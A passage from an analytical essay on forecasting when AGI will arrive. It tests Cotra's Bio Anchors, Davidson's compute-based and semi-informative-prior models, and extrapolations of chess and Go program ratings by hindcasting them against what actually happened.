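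That guess now looks too pessimistic, given how much the time horizons measured by METR have grown since GPT-4. But Yudkowsky specified the exact GPT design and the training techniques of the time. Later models also learned to reason at length, so he could say that his condition no longer applied.

The AI Futures Project judges the older forecasts more favourably. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) calls the method's track record "surprisingly good" and says Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg compare well with their contemporaries. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg both predicted AGI in the late 2020s. That period is not over and AGI has not arrived, so their forecasts look good mainly to people who already expect AGI soon, and the project can't also use them as independent support for its own dates. It also interprets Moravec's 1988 forecast as 2010 and notes that in 1999 he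 moved the date to 2040, so it is unclear which date to score.

### Which input was wrong

Cotra's forecast is recent enough to check input by input. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by Alexander, asks why the forecast now seems about 20 years too late when its premises held up so well. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. Alexander draws on John Crox's 2025 report card, which compared the inputs of Davidson's model with later data from Epoch.

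Cotra and Davidson's forecasts were close on spending and the price of computation, but didn't account for training runs getting longer. Their large error was in algorithms, which they expected to improve by about 30 per cent a year, whereas Epoch's figure is about 200 per cent, or a tripling. Effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6.

The Hernandez and Brown data alone would have given algorithmic progress of about 68 per cent a year. Cotra chose a lower rate because large groups of researchers work directly on narrow benchmarks such as image recognition, whereas nobody could yet optimise for transformative AI. She also said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. According to Alexander, later research found that the measured pace of algorithmic progress varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching a 2012 image classifier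 is an easy task.

The next table shows how far each correction moves the crossing date in a simplified case. It starts from GPT-3's $10^{23}$ FLOP, uses the medium-horizon requirement of $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP, and keeps growth constant.

| Growth used | Effective compute multiplies each year by | Years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | 3.6 | 20.6 |
| Computation corrected | 4.6 | 17.2 |
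| Algorithms corrected | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 | 11.1 |

The algorithmic correction moves the date from about 2041 to about 2033. Cotra's own median was later than 2041 partly because she expected the size of the economy to limit spending. The corrected rate is uncertain. The Longterm Wiki gives a doubling of algorithmic efficiency every 6 to 12 months, which would put the third row at 11 to 15 years.

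The eight-year wait also depends on dropping another of Cotra's assumptions, a limit on how much better algorithms can reduce the computation needed. For the medium-horizon anchor, that limit is a factor of 1,000, which annual tripling would reach in 2026. After that, only computation would grow, and the total wait would be about 19 years, just a year and a half less than in the original forecast. Alexander writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations, but in this example that is true only if the limit is also removed.

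Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had warned that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for rates such as these. An error in a growth rate adds up every year, as in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, so a narrow range for the rate makes the range of dates much too narrow.

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch's numbers. Faster growth alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the requirement from $10^{36}$ to about $2 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP, because he judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. The two changes together gave late 2028, and his average over several scenarios was 2030. About half of the shift therefore comes from that judgement rather than from measured inputs.

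### Do good input forecasts validate the method?

Two forecasters with the same correct inputs could still disagree about the date if one uses the short-horizon anchor and the other the long-horizon anchor, because the two anchors' compute requirements differ by a factor of ten million. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, their dates are almost 13 years apart, and even at 10.7-fold they are nearly 7 years apart. The forecasters could not use records of prices, spending or algorithms to determine which of them is right.

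Alexander thinks the choice of anchor matters little, because the high and low anchors cancel out and leave a plausible one in the middle. That explains why Cotra's average is stable, but not whether it is correct. He also thinks METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor, since AI has long been able to do tasks that take people seconds. But Cotra's horizon describes how soon training gives useful feedback, and a model that gets feedback at every word may still learn to do longer tasks.

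There is better evidence that computation drives capability in general. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls scaling computation the key to AI progress. Alexander points out that models have mostly improved predictably as they grew, with only two obvious breaks in trend, one in training computation around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024. Yudkowsky had expected a change of method that would not fit such curves, and Alexander doesn't think the 2024 break was large enough to count as such a change.

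Effective compute makes the relationship between compute and capability look tighter than it is. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a new method needs to reach the same score. When a model does better than its computation would suggest, they credit the algorithm, which raises the model's effective compute. Some of the agreement between effective compute and capability therefore comes from the definition. Physical computation doesn't have this problem, but few systems have both a computation estimate and a METR time horizon.

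Davidson's model allows a more direct test, because it predicts what AI can do before full automation. In his central estimate, going from automating 1 per cent of tasks to automating all of them takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. If full automation requires $10^{36}$ FLOP, AI should reach 1 per cent at $10^{30}$. Crox put OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, at roughly $10^{27}$. If he was right that such systems could automate 2.5 per cent of research tasks, AI reached that level with less than a thousandth of the effective compute the model required. Davidson's original settings would then have been wrong about how compute translates into capability, as well as about the inputs. This evidence is weak because the 2.5 per cent is a guess, but unlike chip prices, it bears on the compute requirement.

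*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that benchmark trends, especially METR's, are now better evidence than the brain for estimating the compute requirement, and the AI Futures Project no longer bases its estimate on the brain. This replaces a biological guess with measured data, but those data go back only as far as METR's record, even if computer price data go back further.

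## Sixty years of game-playing programs

Programs have played complete games of chess since 1957, which gives chess the longest record of AI capability on a single task. The rules have stayed the same, and programs can play people as well as each other, so humans and machines can be rated on the same scale. Unlike many language-model benchmarks, chess has never become too easy a test, because a stronger program can always play stronger opponents.

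### How Elo ratings work

Chess players measure strength with a rating system devised by Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master. Only the difference between two ratings matters. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent has an expected score per game, counting 1 for a win and a half for a draw, of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A player rated 200 points above their opponent has an expected score of 0.76, so they should collect about 76 points from 100 games. A 100-point rating lead gives an expected score of 0.64. Beginners are rated around 800 and average players around 1,500. Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 is the highest rating any person has reached.

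Elo is a logarithmic scale. Every extra 120 points doubles a player's odds, meaning the player's expected score divided by the opponent's. A program that gains 50 points a year therefore doubles its odds against a fixed opponent about every 2.4 years. A steady yearly gain in Elo is exponential growth in odds, like a straight line on METR's graph. Unlike the units of a capability index, Elo points translate directly into expected results.

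### The chess series

Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, charted the rise of chess programs from a rating of 800 in the mid-1950s to over 2,700 in 1997. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), from the AI-progress research group AI Impacts, suggests that the earliest program on his chart was the Bernstein program of 1957. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected ratings for the years in between and after 1997. One of her main sources was the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) list, which begins in 1984 and ranks programs by their games against each other on standard hardware.

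| Year | Program | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein program | About 800 | Moravec's chart |
| 1980 | Best programs | About 2,000 | Grace's estimate |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation, a 4 MHz machine | 1,631 | SSDF list |
| Late 1980s | HiTech | 2,376 | Games against people |
| 1997 | Deep Blue, IBM's supercomputer | Over 2,700 | Moravec's chart |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2,902 | SSDF list |
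| 2020 | Leading engine in July | 3,558 | SSDF list |

The average gain was 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006 and 47 from 2006 to 2020. Grace puts the long-run rate at about 50. The choice of window matters even in such a long series. Grace found 50 points a year on the Swedish list between 1985 and 2007, but the rate is 58 if the window starts with the Novag machine in 1984 and ends with Rybka in 2006.

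Progress on the Swedish list was mostly smooth. For *Historic trends in chess AI*, AI Impacts searched the years 1984 to 2018 for sudden jumps and measured each by how many years of ordinary progress it equalled. They found no jumps of ten years or more, and one of four years, in 2008. The association switched to faster computers around the time a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, and the average program on the list gained 120 points from the switch. Grace thinks the new program was also a real advance, because two other rating lists jumped around the same time without changing their hardware.

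After that jump, Grace's data show almost no progress up to 2013. A forecaster who looked only at those five years would have predicted a plateau and been very surprised by the rating of 3,558 in 2020.

The data are weakest at the start of the series. AI Impacts could not find Moravec's sources, and early programs played few games against people with ratings. One exception was HiTech, which had played only humans since 1986, according to Time's *In Chicago Playing Hitech Computer Chess*. Most later ratings come from games between programs, a separate pool of players, so the 3,558 is not strictly comparable with Carlsen's 2,882. The people who run a rating list can also change its scale. On one list, the ratings of all the top programs dropped by about 200 points at the start of 2012, although the previous year's software was still available and no weaker.

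The table also mixes different kinds of machine. The rating appears to fall from 2,000 in 1980 to 1,631 in 1984 because the earlier figure is for the best programs on any computer and the later one is for a small commercial machine. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses only the Swedish list and puts the point at which programs passed human level in 2005, with Shredder 9 running on an ordinary processor. That was eight years after Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

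### Computing power and playing strength

Chess programs search through possible moves and replies, so a faster computer can look further ahead. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, tested how much this helped by matching versions of Belle that differed only in how many levels (single moves by one side) they searched. The version that searched three levels scored 4 points out of 20 against the one that searched four, which corresponds to a gap of about 240 rating points.

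According to Grace, each extra level of search was worth about 200 points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. Searching one more level takes about six times the speed, or 2.6 doublings, so each doubling was worth about 77 points in that range. Thompson later recalled that in the early 1980s, when Belle was searching eight levels, he used a figure of 100 and worked out that a program would be world class at 12 or 13.

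Grace attributes roughly half of the progress in chess to hardware, although the estimates are very noisy. Moravec writes that the number of move sequences machines could explore grew ten-million-fold over the forty years of his chart, which is about 23 doublings. Dividing the 1,900-point gain by 23 gives about 82 points per doubling, close to Thompson's result, but this assumes that better software contributed nothing. Grace rejects a similar calculation for 1978 to 1989 for that reason.

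The benefit of extra speed also shrinks as programs improve. For Houdini 3, a chess engine from 2013, doubling the search from about 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added some 300 rating points, but doubling it from 2 million to 4 million added only 79. Go programs had similarly diminishing returns. Steady progress in ratings therefore required more than steadily faster computers, probably better software.

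*The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) gives computing a larger share, estimating that it explains 49 to 94 per cent of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. In all five fields, linear gains in performance took exponential growth in computation. However, such shares are hard to estimate from historical data because hardware and software improved together. Lafond and colleagues had the same difficulty separating the effect of production from the effect of time.

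Running old software on new hardware separates hardware gains from software gains more directly. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared versions of the engine Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The old version needed 32 times as much computation to match the new one, so the software gains were equivalent to five doublings of computing speed. Good home computers became about eight times faster in that period, which is three doublings. Faster hardware closed 30 to 50 per cent of the rating gap, depending on how large the gap is taken to be.

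### A hindcast from the early 1980s

A forecaster in the early 1980s could have extended programs' ratings in a straight line to estimate when a machine would equal the world champion. The champion was then rated about 2,700, but Kasparov later raised the target to 2,851. Each forecast in the next table uses a line through just two points, as a random-walk forecast does.

| First rating | Latest rating | Points a year | Reaches 2,700 | Reaches 2,850 |
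|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 in 1957 | 2,000 in 1980 | 52 | 1993 | 1996 |
| 800 in 1957 | 2,200 in 1981 | 58 | 1990 | 1992 |
| 1,000 in 1950 | 2,000 in 1980 | 33 | 2001 | 2006 |

Deep Blue won its match in 1997, so the first line puts the win one to four years too early. The second line uses the first master-level rating (at least 2,200) by a program, which the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics* date to 1981. The third starts from a chart by L. Stephen Coles that shows a machine rated slightly above 1,000 around 1950. That point is doubtful because Alan Turing did not publish the first program able to play a full game until 1951, and he had worked it out on paper.

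An error in the latest rating moves the forecast date more than an error of the same size in the first. If the 1957 rating was wrong by 200 points, the date when the first line reaches 2,700 moves by two or three years. A 200-point error in the 1980 rating moves it by five to seven years, because it changes both the slope and the distance left to cover. Moravec's unsourced 800 is therefore less of a problem than it first appears.

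The same rate of 52 points a year also works for ordinary computers. Starting from the Novag machine's 1,631 in 1984, it gives 2,700 in about 2004 and 2,850 in 2007. Shredder passed the first level in 2005, and Rybka passed the second in 2006. This success isn't fully independent of the earlier one, because programmers could use the same ideas on large and small machines.

A single famous match is also not enough to date parity. Deep Blue won by 3½ to 2½, and the score was level before the last game. That result corresponds to a lead of about 58 rating points, but six games are far too few to establish one. AI Impacts prefers to date superhuman chess to 2006, when Rybka's rating passed the highest that any human had reached. By that standard, the first line in the table is 10 to 13 years early, although the 2006 record covers only ordinary computers.

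This exercise also involves look-ahead. Moravec and Coles published their charts in the 1990s, and anyone who picks a straight line today knows that chess progress stayed roughly straight. The Swedish list would support a more thorough test. Its yearly leaders from 1984 to 2018 provide 35 values, enough for 435 hindcasts with a window of five changes, but for at most five hindcasts no two of which share a yearly change.

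### What people predicted

In 1986 David Levy, an International Master and computer-chess writer, extrapolated program ratings from 1967 to 1985 and projected that a computer would defeat the world champion in 1994, three years before Deep Blue did. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), a newsgroup discussion, reported this projection from a book Levy wrote with Monty Newborn.

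AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell* quotes the two AI pioneers' 1958 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They had no trend to extend, because the first complete chess program was about a year old. Raising a program's rating from 800 to 2,700 in ten years would have required gains of 190 points a year, almost four times the rate that followed.

At a conference in Edinburgh in August 1968, Levy beat the AI researcher John McCarthy at chess, and McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong, as Levy and Newborn (1982) recount in *The Levy Bet*. McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, took half each. Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7 by 3½ to 1½, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

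At the 1989 computer chess championship, 43 computer scientists and strong players gave widely different dates for when they expected a machine to reach world-champion level. The median answer was about 2000, and the mean was 2005, excluding those who answered "never". Feng-hsiung Hsu, who was building the machine that became Deep Blue, said 1994. Levy said 2014, twenty years later than the date he had extrapolated.

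The median expert and Levy's line both missed by three years, in opposite directions. This one event shows how badly a single well-informed person can forecast, but it can't show that extrapolation beats a panel of experts. Hans Berliner, who developed HiTech, predicted in early 1989 that a machine would be stronger than Kasparov within three years, according to the newspaper column *'Deep Thought' in chess*. Kasparov told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that no computer would beat the best player before the end of the century. He had already been wrong in January 1988, when he answered "No way" to reporters who asked if a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000, as Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) recall. Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen later that year.

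Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Cray Blitz, moved his estimate in the wrong direction. He had said 2000 in the survey, but by 1993 he thought 2010 to 2020 more likely. His reason was that programs couldn't judge whether an isolated passed pawn (one with no friendly pawns beside it and no enemy pawns able to stop it) was a strength or a weakness, and they couldn't search far enough ahead to find out. The difficulty was real, and he had studied it for years, but his forecast assumed that programmers had to solve it before a machine could beat the champion. He also thought Deep Blue's tactics would be nearly overwhelming if it could search 14 levels, but he doubted that it would reach that depth.

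### Go and learned search

Amateur Go ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner down to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan up to 7 dan. Professionals have nine further dan grades. A difference of one amateur rank is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board at the start.

Grace estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Part of her evidence comes from a contest that ran until 2000, in which the best program played strong teenagers training to become professionals. The handicap at which programs could win fell by a little under a stone a year on average, but it dropped from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year and didn't change for three years in another period. From the late 2000s, programs' ratings on the KGS server, where they played people online, rose by about one stone a year. By then, leading programs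 had adopted a new method that evaluated positions by playing out many random games, but the long-run rate of improvement had hardly changed.

By 2013 the best programs were at roughly 5 or 6 dan on KGS. Improving by one stone a year, they would reach 7 dan, roughly the level of a new professional, in one or two years. Eight more steps lead to the top professional grade. By a common rule of thumb, each is worth a third of a stone, so they would take another 2.7 years, and programs would match top professionals in 2017 or 2018. If each step is worth a full stone, that would happen in 2022 or 2023.

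Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked Go player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. It used neural networks, trained partly on its own games, to choose which moves to search and to judge positions. The hindcast gets the date right if it uses the smaller grades, but someone who already knows the date can easily prefer that conversion. The hindcast also predicts only when programs would reach the top, and the pace of progress after that was very different.

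*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that the version of AlphaGo announced in October 2017 beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. This implies a lead of about 363 Elo points, or seven years of progress at the chess rate. If a stone is worth 200 points among very strong players, the gain was nearly two stones in five months, compared with less than half a stone under the old trend. Games between versions of one program tend to overstate progress, but probably not by enough to explain the difference. The old trend predicted the year of parity but did not describe progress once programs learned from their own games.

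In chess, the same change of method made little difference to the series. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that taught itself chess, had a rating just below 3,500 in 2017, according to its developers. Extending the line from Rybka's 2,902 in 2006 at 43 to 50 points a year gives between 3,375 and 3,450. AlphaZero was about one to three years ahead of that trend, if ratings from different pools are comparable at all. Learning had more to add in Go because hand-written rules for judging positions had worked much less well there than in chess, where they had succeeded for decades.

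### From beginner to champion

The range of human ability is wide when measured by how long game-playing programs took to cross it. Chess programs took 40 years to go from beginner level in 1957 to Deep Blue's victory, or 49 if the end point is Rybka's rating. They needed 24 years to get from beginner to master and at least another 16 to get from master to champion. Go programs were better than human beginners by 1987 and took at least 30 more years to reach the top of the human range.

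These figures are some evidence that a machine which reaches ordinary human level need not pass the best humans soon afterwards. They also depend on how fast researchers and computers were improving at the time. AlphaGo's progress in 2017 shows that a program can improve much faster, although in this case the improvement was above the level of the best humans.

Neither series can show how progress spreads from one task to another. Deep Blue's victory in chess came 20 years before AlphaGo beat Ke Jie at Go, even though both games have fixed rules and no hidden information. In the 1990s, when chess programs were nearly as strong as the world champion, Go programs still needed handicaps of more than ten stones against teenagers. Forecasting when one system will do many kinds of work would require a record of progress on many tasks.

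Games are also unusually favourable to machines. A program can play millions of games at almost no cost, and each has a clear result. Turing and the mathematician Claude Shannon took up chess around 1950, before programs had made any progress at it, so they can't have chosen it for that progress. Forecasters today, by contrast, choose chess and Go partly because both have good records and a clear endpoint, when a machine beat the champion.

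Grace's report shows how much such choices matter. In competitions for programs that solve satisfiability problems, a kind of logic puzzle, performance improved by 5 to 15 per cent a year. A researcher who picked problems afterwards to illustrate progress found much larger improvements. One of his problems took over 3,000 seconds to solve in 1994 and a hundredth of a second in 2001.

Other choices would have made progress look too slow. Grace's report also quotes Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, who thought that software for vision and language usually levelled off well below human ability. Roger Moore, a speech researcher also quoted in the report, thought that error rates in transcribing conversation were approaching a floor of 20 to 50 per cent, but they have since fallen well below that. In 2013, a forecaster could have used decades of data to predict either steady progress in AI,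 based on chess, or very little, based on speech recognition.

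## Base rates drawn from past research goals

A forecaster who doesn't know which record of AI progress to trust can instead ask how often researchers achieve goals as ambitious as AGI. Davidson (2021) took this approach in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, two years before he built the takeoff model described earlier. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Once a year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI research and whether AGI exists yet, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI by some later date. That probability is a prior, a starting point before looking at more detailed evidence.

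### Laplace's rule and Davidson's repair

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen on each of the past $N$ days. His rule of succession adds two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and uses the fraction of days with a sunrise, $(N+1)/(N+2)$, as the probability of another. For AGI, each year of research is a trial. By the end of 2020, 64 trials had failed, so the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20 per cent chance over the 16 years to 2036.

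Davidson thinks this is far too high. Before any research had taken place, the rule would have given AGI a 50 per cent chance in the first year and a 91 per cent chance in the first ten. Counting months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99 per cent, although nothing about the research has changed.

He keeps the idea of learning from failures but replaces the initial 50 per cent with a lower first-trial probability, $1/m$. After $n$ failed years, the chance of success in the next year is $1/(m+n)$. To get the chance of at least one success in the next $k$ years, we multiply the yearly chances of failure and subtract the result from 1. Almost everything in the product cancels:

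$$P = 1 - \frac{m+n-1}{m+n} \times \frac{m+n}{m+n+1} \times \dots \times \frac{m+n+k-2}{m+n+k-1} = \frac{k}{m+n+k-1}$$

Laplace's rule is the case $m = 2$. Davidson's central choice is $m = 300$, which gives a probability of 16/379, or 4.2 per cent, for AGI by 2036. Before any failures are observed, it implies an even chance of success within 299 years.

The formula assumes one "virtual success", Davidson's term for a setting that controls how quickly failures lower the probability. He also considers a value of one half reasonable, which makes each failure count double. The forecast for 2036 then falls only to 3.6 per cent, because 64 failures are not very surprising for a project expected to take centuries.

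A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method written with help from Epoch AI, objected that AGI research had no clear "first trial", let alone a sensible probability for one. Davidson agrees that research isn't really a series of independent trials. He argues that the trials can be used to generate a distribution over the total effort AGI will take, and that other reasonable distributions based on the same views about difficulty would change his forecast by less than a factor of two. The objection still applies to those views, since someone has to justify choosing 299 years, rather than 99 or 999, as the time needed for an even chance of AGI.

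### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson used four reference classes.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3000; about 1/300 (conservative) or 1/50 (optimistic) | Most |
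| High-impact technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | About ten such projects, with fewer than 0.5 successes expected in ten years | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two past cases, adjusted for the pace of technological progress | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | How long conjectures stayed open, from data by AI Impacts | About 1/170 | Least |

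The list contains only projects that succeeded, and AGI may be harder than most of them. If the 11 successes were typical of ambitious research, their median of 75 years would imply a first-trial probability of 1/76. Davidson says he tried to allow for the selection of successes, and his conservative figure of 1/300 is about a quarter of that probability, but no data determine the size of this discount.

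The class of projects under way in 2020 serves as a check on the others. If the same method gave a high probability to every ambitious technology, it would predict many transformative inventions that nobody expects. Davidson puts little trust in the exact limits he derived this way. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post announcing the work, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, similarly argues that the prior should also work for other technologies in these classes, such as mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality.

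Mathematical conjectures have the best data, because AI Impacts collected them without explicitly selecting for difficulty and each is either settled or still open. But they also seem the least like AGI, since proving a theorem may have little in common with building a machine that can do nearly all cognitive work. Davidson considers all four arguments fairly weak. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a probability of AGI by 2036 between 1.5 and 8.9 per cent.

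Davidson's reviewers suggested other reference classes. One was ancient ambitions, such as immortality and turning lead into gold. Another was the time from an invention's conception to its construction, as with computers from Babbage to Turing. Davidson didn't work out what these would imply. The ancient ambitions would presumably give a very low probability, although one of the reviewers' examples, flying to the Moon, has been achieved.

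### Counting researchers or computation

AGI seems more likely to arrive in a year when a hundred thousand people work on AI than in a year when ten do, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1 per cent increase in total researcher-years to date. He assumed that his calendar-year prior suited a field growing at 4.3 per cent a year, the average for American research since 1930, and estimated from counts of published papers that AI was growing at about 11 per cent. On these figures, one year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years, and the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4 to 8 per cent.

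In a third version, a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. Davidson assumed that five doublings of computation had the same effect as one doubling of researcher-years, based loosely on the image-recognition study that Cotra also used. This gives a probability of 7 per cent if the largest training run in 2036 costs 100 million dollars and 13 per cent if it costs 100 billion. He averaged these results with others based on biological quantities, such as the computation performed by evolution, and got 15 per cent.

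For his overall estimate, he initially gave a weight of 30 per cent to each of the three versions and 10 per cent to the possibility that AGI can't be built. He then moved weight towards the versions that made the absence of AGI in 2020 less surprising. This gave a probability of 8 per cent that AGI would be built by 2036, and other inputs he found plausible gave probabilities from 1 to 18 per cent.

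### Running the formula from 1980 and 2000

The calendar-year version is easy to backcast because it needs only a start year and a first-trial probability. At the end of 1980, AI research had failed to produce AGI for 24 years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 ($m = 300$), the chance of AGI in the next 20 years is 20/(300 + 24 + 19), or 5.8 per cent. Laplace's rule gives 20/45, or 44 per cent. At the end of 2000, after 44 years without AGI, the 20-year chances are 5.5 per cent with $m = 300$ and 31 per cent with Laplace's rule.

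The table also shows the effect of counting failures from a different year. Davidson considers 1945, when the first digital computer appeared, and 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a human brain may use.

| Counting failures from | Forecast made at end of | $m=2$ (Laplace) | $m=100$ | $m=300$ | $m=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 1980 | 44% | 14% | 5.8% | 1.9% |
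| 1956 | 2000 | 31% | 12% | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| 1945 | 1980 | 36% | 13% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| 1945 | 2000 | 26% | 11% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 2000 | 95% | 17% | 6.3% | 2.0% |

The start year matters a lot under Laplace's rule, which gives a 95 per cent chance of AGI by 2020 if the count begins in 2000. With $m = 300$, all five forecasts are between 5.3 and 6.3 per cent. A forecaster who starts with a low probability learns little from failures, so the number of failures hardly changes the forecast. The same is true of present forecasts. Davidson concludes that a probability below about 5 per cent for 2036 would have to come mainly from an initial belief that AGI was very hard, and that the decades of failure alone can't justify it.

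Some of the inputs contain look-ahead. The start year of 2000 relies on a 2020 estimate of the brain's computing power. Davidson also chose his range of first-trial probabilities in 2021, and one of his reasons for avoiding values much above 1/100 was that they lead to odd conclusions after 64 failures, an argument nobody could have used in 1956. For example, if someone starts with a first-trial probability of 1/10 and a 20 per cent chance that AGI is impossible, the failures raise the chance that it is impossible to 67 per cent by 2020, which he finds implausible.

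The researcher-year version also relies on hindsight. It gives about 12 per cent from 1980 and 11 per cent from 2000 if Davidson's 11 per cent growth rate is used throughout. He took that rate from papers published over the two decades to 2019. A forecaster in 1980 would have had to predict the field's growth, just as Wright's law requires a forecast of production. Hindsight would be even harder to avoid in the computation version, because training runs began to grow much faster only around 2010.

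The simple formula also makes AGI more likely to arrive in 1957 than in any later year, although nobody could have built it so quickly. Davidson tried a version in which AGI has several independent parts, each with its own prior, and arrives only when all are finished. If there are two parts and the chance of AGI in the first hundred years is still 25 per cent, the probability for the first 20 years falls from 6.3 per cent to 2.8 per cent. For the 20 years after 1980 it is 5.9 per cent, almost the same as in the simple version. The shape of the prior would therefore matter much more for a backcast from 1956 than for one from 1980.

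### Why the backcast can't choose a prior

AGI did not arrive in either 20-year period, so the lowest forecast gets the best score. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The next table counts failures from 1956.

| First-trial probability | Forecast for 1981–2000 | Brier score | Chance the prior gave to no AGI by 2020 | Forecast for 2021–2036 |
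|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 44% | 0.198 | 1.5% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 0.020 | 61% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.8% | 0.003 | 82% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.9% | 0.0004 | 94% | 1.5% |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 100% | 0% |

A forecaster who had declared AGI impossible in 1956 would have a perfect Brier score. Other sensible scoring rules would also favor that forecast, because they give a better score to a lower probability when the event doesn't happen. Adding more forecast dates wouldn't help, because even if a forecaster ran the formula from every year since 1956, a probability of zero would score best each time.

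The absence of AGI by 2020 is good evidence against Laplace's rule, because it was over 50 times as probable with a first-trial probability of 1/300 as under that rule. But compared with 1/300, it was only about 1.1 times as probable with 1/1000, and 1.2 times as probable if AGI is impossible. Anyone who thought 1/300 and 1/1000 equally plausible in 1956 should therefore have thought them nearly equally plausible in 2020, even though the forecasts they give for 2036 differ by almost a factor of three.

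A forecast of 5.8 per cent also should not lose much credit just because the event did not happen. If such forecasts are well calibrated, the event should fail to happen in about 94 of 100 similar cases. But AGI is only one case, and it did not arrive in any past window, which makes calibration hard to check.

The method also leaves out nearly everything that has happened inside AI research. Five years without AGI after 2020 lower the simple forecast for 2036 from 4.2 to 2.9 per cent, and Davidson calculated that his overall estimate would fall from 8.0 to 4.6 per cent. Over the same period, METR's time horizons for the best models grew from seconds to hours. Davidson intended forecasters to adjust the prior for such evidence, but a backcast of the prior alone can't show whether they would adjust it well.

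### Milestones that did happen

A forecaster can obtain positive cases by applying the formula to goals that researchers have reached. Suppose someone at the end of 1980 had used it to estimate the chance that a program would beat the world chess champion by the end of 2000, again counting failures from 1956. The formula uses no information about chess, so it gives the same probabilities, 5.8 per cent with $m = 300$ and 44 per cent under Laplace's rule. Deep Blue won in 1997. The table shows how adding this positive case changes the scores.

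| First-trial probability | Brier score, AGI | Brier score, chess | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 0.198 | 0.309 | 0.253 |
| 1/100 | 0.020 | 0.740 | 0.380 |
| 1/300 | 0.003 | 0.887 | 0.445 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The order is now reversed, with Laplace's rule first and the prior of zero last. This doesn't show that Laplace's rule is better in general, because the ranking depends largely on which milestones are chosen. Laplace's rule did well here because it gave both goals a probability near one half, and one of the two was reached. If one goal in ten had been reached, a forecast of 10 per cent for each would have done best.

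An analyst choosing milestones today already knows the outcomes. Famous successes are easier to remember than research goals that were never met, so a list made from memory will probably contain too many successes. Deliberately adding unsolved problems can bias the list toward failures, and the analyst has no neutral rule for how many to add.

Choosing a first-trial probability for each milestone raises the same problem. Davidson doesn't recommend using one value for everything. He says a grandmaster-level chess program, for example, would call for different reference classes from AGI, but he concedes that the adjustment would be highly subjective. Someone who knows that computers beat the best human players at chess in 1997 and at Go twenty years later can easily think of reasons why chess deserved the higher probability.

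A list of goals written before the outcomes were known would be better, because nobody could have picked goals they knew would succeed. The proposal for the Dartmouth meeting is one such list, with aims that included machines that use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. But the proposal set no test for any of these aims, so a judge today has to decide what counts as using language and when a machine first did it. A judge who has talked to a modern chatbot may set a very different standard than a judge in 1980 would have.

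Near the end of the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson proposed a wider backtest for future work. It would use a list of developments that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century to check whether his method would have been well calibrated. Such a list would include many fields, and some entries would have failed. Whoever ran the test would still have to set the first-trial probabilities using only what people knew in 1920.

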